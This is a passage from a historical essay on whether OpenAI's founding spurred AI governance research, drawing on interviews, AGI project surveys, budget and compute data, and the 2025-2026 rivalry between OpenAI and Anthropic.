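Dafoe described how he came to the subject in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had been interested in AI since he was a student, when a graph of growing computer power in a book by Ray Kurzweil impressed him. He meant to study AI as a political scientist but was drawn to war and peace between great powers instead. For years he told friends there was still time, because machines could not beat people at Go. He planned to turn to AI after getting tenure. Then DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, which "activated" him, and he contacted Bostrom.

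The written record fits this memory. Bostrom thanked Dafoe in his April 2016 paper, so the two were in touch soon after AlphaGo appeared and OpenAI launched. The dates alone cannot show which event moved Dafoe, but he had a specific reason to remember Go, because he had been using it as a test of whether AI was urgent. When he gave the interview, ChatGPT had not yet made OpenAI famous, and the institute he was running had nothing obvious to gain from crediting a DeepMind program.

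Dafoe's account of the whole field is less informative, because Wiblin had asked whether AlphaGo or *Superintelligence* explained the growing interest, and Dafoe agreed that both had mattered a great deal. He added his own view that governance research had grown for the same reasons as AI safety research, but about two years later, because AI researchers had noticed the problem before social scientists did. People at Asilomar in January 2017 had made the same comparison with Puerto Rico. If they were right, the growth of 2017 could have come from causes already at work before OpenAI launched.

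Dafoe did not see much of a race between companies. He called talk of an arms race between Google and Facebook hyperbole and worried more about governments. Vladimir Putin had told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and had also promised to share Russia's AI. That promise reminded Dafoe of OpenAI's early position.

In June 2017, Wiblin (2017) asked Brundage in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* which questions mattered most. Brundage was especially concerned about getting developers to use good safety methods when competition between companies or countries gave them a reason not to. As a rough example, he suggested that developers might have to accept safety monitoring in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power. A fairly small number of organisations had most of the talent and computers, which helped because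 a small group might agree to be cautious in the last stages of development.

He said he moved from energy policy to AI because the subject was neglected and work on it could make a big difference. He cited FHI's 2013 model for the idea of a race. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were playing a positive role and recommended them as places to work. But he also listed openness among his interests, and OpenAI's launch had done more than anything else to make it a subject of debate.

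In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Brundage recalled that OpenAI's launch had excited him so much that he "stayed up all night writing down thoughts on the significance of it". This is the most direct evidence that the launch set a governance researcher to work. In the same passage, however, he wrote that he had decided around 2012 to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission. His review of *Superintelligence* and his comments on AI races, both from 2015, confirm that he was working on the subject before the launch. He joined FHI in July 2016, according to staff dates in the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*. The launch may have influenced what he studied there, but he did not say what he wrote that night or whether he used any of it.

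Brundage had also spent six years at OpenAI by 2024, and admitted that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from the inside. He was saying goodbye to colleagues, which gave him a reason to remember being excited from the start. This casts more doubt on how he described his feelings than on the basic story, since a person with his interests would naturally have paid attention to a billion-dollar AI laboratory.

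### Alexander's lost plan

Scott Alexander gave a very different account of the launch in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He recalled that everyone working on alignment in the early 2010s had mainly wanted to avoid an AI race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they planned to let it go slowly and get everything right. Alexander wrote that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI.

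If there was a plan to rely on one careful laboratory, OpenAI's launch could have created a need for governance research. People who trust a single laboratory have little use for studies of how laboratories might reach an agreement, but those studies become useful once there is a second one. On this account, people had feared a race for years before the launch made it a practical problem.

Some earlier evidence supports Alexander. FHI published its race model in 2013, and the 2017 LessWrong essay also assumed that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead. But in December 2015 Alexander had written that a race was already under way. He wrote his later account three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were clearly competing. He also described DeepMind as seeking a lead in 2008, although Hassabis was presenting it as a new company in 2011. And the plan, if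 it existed, belonged to the AI-risk community, so companies such as Facebook had no reason to follow it.

The evidence for another story about despair in 2015 is even weaker. Yudkowsky once said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", and a commenter on *What just happened*, a LessWrong retrospective, presumed that he meant after OpenAI's founding. Even if the commenter is right, the remark shows only that the launch upset him, not that it led anyone to study governance.

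### Other causes

*Superintelligence* has the most support as a cause. Beckstead, Dafoe and Brundage all pointed to it before OpenAI became famous, and Sandberg said FHI's finances began to grow with the book's success. The University of Oxford also noted that the head of Open Philanthropy had named the book as one reason he came to take AI risk seriously. Oxford wrote this for a national assessment that rewards universities for the influence of their research, so it had an incentive to credit its own book. Open Philanthropy's reasons for the 2017 grant are better evidence, since a funder gains little by praising the people it funds. These accounts are not independent of one another, however, because Beckstead's employer funded FHI, where Dafoe and Brundage worked. The book also helped to alarm Musk, so some of its influence may have come through OpenAI.

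Progress in AI explains the timing better than a book from 2014 does. Sandberg, who linked the urgency of governance to deep learning, also credited FHI with noticing the danger of races early. An institute's history of itself is likely to make such claims, but the 2013 model supports this one. His account of how FHI's governance work began does not mention OpenAI's launch. The omission is more striking because he wrote in 2024, when hindsight would have encouraged him to give OpenAI a larger part. AlphaGo, the example that influenced Dafoe, came too late to explain the founding of the strategic centre but could explain that of the Yale group.

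All of this required money. By 2016 the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors had given FHI a little over £4 million in eleven years, and the 2018 grant alone offered three times as much. Open Philanthropy gave mostly because of the importance of AI and the quality of Bostrom's work. Its arrival is hard to separate from OpenAI's because they came so close together, and *What just happened?* uses the two events together to date a change in alignment research. Without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would still have launched, but Dafoe's group would have had to find much of its money elsewhere.

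China's AI plan of July 2017 came too late to have prompted the founding of any of these groups except possibly the Oxford programme, and four months before the plan, Open Philanthropy had already explained the grant that partly paid for that programme. According to Kumar, the Yale group intended from the start to study great-power peace and track international investment in AI. The plan gave researchers more to work on. FHI published Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy in March 2018, and China became one of GovAI's regular subjects.

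Dafoe's background may explain the focus on states better than China's plan does. He had written his doctorate on great-power politics and would probably have approached AI in those terms whatever OpenAI did. If FHI had found a specialist in competition between companies to lead its programme, the same money might have paid for much more research on OpenAI and DeepMind.

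## Whether competition among AI laboratories had changed

Researchers wrote about AI races for years while knowing very little about who was racing. Earlier surveys of AGI research had covered the technical designs of selected projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every project and record the facts that mattered for policy. The survey came out in November 2017, almost two years after OpenAI's launch and four months after Dafoe finished the first draft of his research agenda. Budgets, pay, computing power and published work help show how strong a rival OpenAI was in those years.

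### Counting AGI projects

Baum found 45 active projects in 2017. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found 72, but most of the increase came from a wider search. They added a database of companies, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. When they recounted the 2017 projects with the new methods, they found 70. By 2020, thirteen of those had become inactive and fifteen new ones had started, a net increase of two.

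The recount could be wrong in either direction. The team could not search GitHub as it was in 2017, so it may have missed projects that had since disappeared. But it could also find projects that had worked quietly in 2017 and gone public later, while it had no such chance to find projects working quietly in 2020.

The dates are a bigger problem for the argument about OpenAI. A project counted as active in 2017 if it had published anything, even a blog post, between 2015 and 2017. OpenAI launched in December 2015, so the 2017 figure mixes activity from before and after the launch. The surveys suggest that the field changed little between 2017 and 2020, but they contain no earlier count.

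They also treat a hobbyist's project and DeepMind as one project each. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects by size, but their top band starts at about 50 full-time staff, so a laboratory with 52 employees, as OpenAI had in 2016, could share a band with one that had 700. They left out deep learning groups that didn't say they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to list. That excludes much of the commercial research with which OpenAI competed for staff.

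Fitzgerald and colleagues took several of their questions from the 2013 race model, in which the danger depends on the number of teams, their enmity and how close they are in capability. The answers were fairly reassuring. The number of projects was stable, the largest were more than 100 times the size of the smallest, and more than half said they wanted to benefit humanity. But they acknowledged that size is a crude measure of capability, and a stated wish to benefit humanity is weak evidence of how a company would feel if a rival won. Most projects were also doing nothing about AGI safety.

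The 2020 survey found only nine projects with identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research, and no large government projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. They relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they could have missed a secret programme. But if they were right, scholars who wrote about the United States and China in 2017 were writing about a possible future just as much as those who wrote about OpenAI and DeepMind.

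### Budgets, staff and pay

OpenAI had announced a billion dollars in commitments, but its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, are those of a small organisation. DeepMind had to file accounts in Britain, and three articles reported what it spent on staff: Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*.

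| Year | OpenAI, all spending | DeepMind, staff costs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | launched in December | £44.2 million (about $58 million) |
| 2016 | $11.2 million | £104.7 million (about $136 million) |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | £200 million (about $260 million) |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | £398 million (about $484 million) |

(The dollar figures for DeepMind use the exchange rates in the news reports.)

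DeepMind's total expenses were £164 million in 2016, about 19 times OpenAI's, and £333.8 million in 2017, about 15 times OpenAI's. In 2017 DeepMind gave £8.1 million to universities, nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in total the year before. The ratio of DeepMind's spending to OpenAI's probably rose again in 2018, when OpenAI's spending grew by 80% and DeepMind's staff costs doubled. The comparison is rough because DeepMind also employed doctors for its health projects and did work for Google, such as cooling its data centers, but those activities could hardly explain a fifteenfold difference.

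OpenAI was also short of cash. It had started with a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. At the end of 2016 it had about $1.9 million in cash and savings, according to Siviq, which reproduces non-profits' tax returns. That was enough for two months at that year's rate of spending. Donors presumably stood ready to give more, but OpenAI did not have a billion dollars in the bank.

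DeepMind and OpenAI were closer in staff numbers. DeepMind had about 250 people when Bostrom spoke to a reporter, probably in autumn 2016, about five times as many as OpenAI. Hassabis put DeepMind's staff at around 700 in 2017, and OpenAI had about 100 people when Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018.

In 2016, OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, another well-known machine-learning scientist, about $800,000. Their combined pay was almost a quarter of the laboratory's spending. Even so, Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times as much, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. The same article reported that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

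DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in OpenAI's first full year. Some of the money may have gone to keeping people from joining OpenAI, since Altman had heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. But DeepMind was also hiring quickly, and its staff costs roughly doubled again in each of the next two years. One year of figures from before the launch is too little to show whether the growth sped up afterwards.

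The tax filings stop being useful after 2018, because OpenAI moved most of its work into a for-profit arm. The non-profit reported expenses of only $3.3 million for 2019.

### Computing power

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave the best-known measure of how fast the field was moving. It estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI saw this as a reason to start work on safety and malicious use immediately, since systems far beyond those of 2018 might soon arrive.

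The true rate was probably slower. OpenAI had fitted its trend line to only 15 AI systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. At that rate, the computing used in training would have grown a little over a thousandfold in the roughly five years OpenAI's chart covers. Sevilla and colleagues thought the earlier estimate had merged two trends. Computing for most systems grew steadily, but from late 2015 large companies also trained a few models that needed 10 to 100 times as much as the rest. A single line drawn from the earlier, ordinary systems to these larger models is too steep.

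Sevilla and colleagues date the start of a jump in the computing power used to train the largest AI models to September 2015, three months before OpenAI existed. The jump began with AlphaGo, so DeepMind made it before OpenAI was a competitor, although the timing seems to fit the idea that OpenAI's launch set off a race. Sevilla and colleagues were also unsure that the jump was real, because they had fewer than twenty of the giant models and had picked them out by intuition, justifying the choice afterwards.

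The systems on OpenAI's chart also give some idea of who was ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the most computing power. Others came from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and OpenAI had one, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*.

Yet DeepMind's much larger budget may have given it only a limited advantage. OpenAI thought the hardware behind the largest training runs of 2018 cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that one run used up much less than that. A laboratory spending $28.7 million a year could therefore attempt a run of that size if it concentrated on one project. OpenAI did so within a few years with its language model GPT-3, which used more computing than any other model of 2020 and 1.5 times as much as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017, according to an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite. On this measure, OpenAI was well behind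 DeepMind when governance researchers began writing about races, but had caught up by 2020.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released little in its first year, although critics of the launch had feared what it might make public. Its tax return for 2016 lists "nearly half a dozen comprehensive research papers" and a test version of OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks on which researchers can compare learning programs. Gym made experiments easier to run, but nobody could have turned it into a dangerous AI by adding computing power.

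The return also describes an intention to share OpenAI's "plans and capabilities along the way". Bostrom had treated the choices to share these as separate from the choice to publish code.

OpenAI was not unusual in publishing its work, either. Baum found that most AGI projects released at least some open-source code. OpenAI helped its rivals to some extent, since DeepMind had used one of its algorithms by July 2017, but university and company laboratories were already helping one another in this way. OpenAI was more unusual in what it promised to do once the technology became more powerful, and Alexander and Bostrom were mainly judging that promise.

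OpenAI first held back a prominent model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The language model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because of concerns about malicious uses. It then released larger versions in stages. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI expected to release the largest version, with 1.558 billion parameters, within a few months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its plans, and it did so that November.

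OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 surprised people because AI researchers normally shared their models, as Howard (2019) pointed out the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Howard reported that academics who worked on language were mostly critical. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI must be withholding it for publicity.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it worried about what people might do with a text generator, not because it feared losing control of the model or helping a competitor finish AGI first. That concern is closer to Bostrom's remarks about surveillance tools and autonomous weapons than to Alexander's worry about a hard takeoff. By then Bostrom's paper on openness was almost three years old. When he wrote it, OpenAI had barely begun to publish and had not yet faced a hard choice about what to release.

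### Second contender or late entrant

The best argument for counting OpenAI as a second serious contender at its launch, despite its small size, is that few organisations with real money were trying to build AGI. When a reporter asked Bostrom who was ahead, he said DeepMind was probably the biggest group "specifically focused on solving general intelligence", according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind is winning the race to develop human-level artificial intelligence*. A company could be very good at recognising photographs or translating web pages without wanting to build AGI. OpenAI did want to build it, and had one of the world's best machine-learning scientists and donors who might give it much more money. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues counted it among the four largest AGI projects, along with DeepMind and two academic efforts that were pursuing AGI by a very different route,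 simulating the brain.

But Bostrom gave OpenAI a minor role in his answer. After DeepMind he named Facebook and Baidu, mentioned that there were "some others", and then named OpenAI. He had published a paper about openness a few months earlier and knew as much about the laboratory as almost any outsider. If he had thought OpenAI's launch had given DeepMind its first serious rival, he would probably have named OpenAI second.

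Other evidence suggests that the competition predated OpenAI. Facebook had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it. The rapid growth in training compute began around 2010, and the chart of notable systems includes work by Baidu and Microsoft from around the time of OpenAI's launch. Without OpenAI, these companies would still have been bidding for the same scientists and building larger models. They might have paid the scientists less, and more of the scientists would presumably have stayed at Google.

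Much of this disagreement is about two kinds of competition, one for talent and results in AI and the other to build AGI. Companies were already competing for talent and results before December 2015, and OpenAI joined them as a small participant. Far fewer were openly competing to build AGI, so one newcomer made more difference in that group. The 2013 model is about this smaller group, but it assigns strength to teams at random, and OpenAI did not start out as a typical team. From 2016 to 2018 it was a minor rival that many people expected to become a major one, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million on that expectation.

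If so, researchers who wrote about laboratory races in those years were not responding to a measurable change in how the laboratories behaved. They may have seen the launch as a sign that a race was coming. A billion-dollar announcement can alarm people before anyone has spent the money, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how little money it had. But the same researchers could have expected a race for other reasons. DeepMind's victory at Go was also a sign of one, and far more people heard about it.

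None of these measures shows how much safety work each laboratory did or skipped, which is the most important factor in the race models. The 2020 survey recorded whether a project had any dedicated safety work, but not whether competition had reduced that work. OpenAI could have made DeepMind less careful without any trace in the accounts, or more careful if scientists preferred to work for laboratories that took safety seriously.

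### The race in 2025 and 2026

Competition between laboratories is now much more evident. OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the claim that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between them. Critics of OpenAI's launch had feared this kind of competition in 2015.

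The 2017 LessWrong essay had predicted that OpenAI would help more competitors through its publications. Anthropic's founders instead learned the work by doing it at OpenAI. Keeping papers secret would not have prevented that, and a laboratory worried about rivals has few ways to stop its best people from leaving.

Musk drew a similar conclusion in a July 2026 interview with the editor of *The Economist*, summarised in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI, and he pointed to Anthropic's split from OpenAI as evidence that his plan had sped up the race instead of slowing it. He came close to admitting that his critics were right. But Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier and owned a competing AI company, so he had reasons to describe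 OpenAI as a good idea that had gone wrong. He also could not know how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI.

Musk suggested a remedy that resembles the coordination research of 2017 to 2020. Leading laboratories would have a week or two to examine one another's models before release, on the theory that a rival has every reason to report problems honestly. But a rival would also have a reason to exaggerate problems, and could benefit commercially from an early look at a competitor's best model. Dafoe's question about what counts as compliance would also remain, because the laboratories would have to agree on which problems were serious enough to delay a release.

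Open-weight models are a test of Bostrom's argument that openness makes competition closer. The best of them have come within months of the frontier, though the gap would be larger if measured against models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

In January 2017 Bostrom guessed that the leader might be only a few months ahead if laboratories shared a lot. Laboratories now share much less about their methods, yet the leader is only about that far ahead. Something other than openness must be keeping the gap small, perhaps staff moving between companies or several companies being able to afford enormous amounts of computing.

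Critics in 2015 worried that a leading laboratory would publish everything and give careless people access to dangerous technology. OpenAI has instead kept its best models closed, and the most capable open-weight models come from companies trying to catch up.

### What a correct forecast can show

The papers of 2016 to 2018 could be influenced only by what people knew or expected at the time, and those expectations had several possible sources. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had described a dangerous race between AI teams in 2013, and a reader who took their model seriously could have predicted much of the present competition without ever hearing of OpenAI. OpenAI's position in 2026 at the centre of the race those papers described is therefore not evidence that they were reactions to it.

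OpenAI's later success is almost no evidence about what prompted the governance research. In early 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. If it had closed the following year, Bostrom's paper, Dafoe's agenda and the Asilomar principles would still exist, and their authors would have had the same reasons for writing them. Historians would probably link those reasons less to OpenAI, but only because it would have become a minor part of the history of AI.

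People who bet on OpenAI in particular are a partial exception. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that OpenAI would probably matter a great deal if transformative AI came within 20 years, and its judgement now looks good. That makes it a little more likely that people close to the laboratory had seen real strength in it and were not just impressed by the announcement. But few governance researchers made such a specific prediction. Most expected competition in general, which was a fairly safe guess in a fast-growing industry.

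The same outcome also fits theories that contradict each other. Hibbard, who defended openness against Alexander, expected the first powerful AIs to need so much computing that only a few institutions could build them. His prediction fits frontier AI development in 2026 at least as well as Alexander's scenario of a careless individual working alone from a stolen design.

The research may even have helped cause the race, if its warnings persuaded people to enter it. Musk had read and recommended *Superintelligence* before he helped to found OpenAI, and Amodei had advised Dafoe on his research agenda before he left to start Anthropic. Both men took the dangers of AI seriously and concluded that they should build it themselves.
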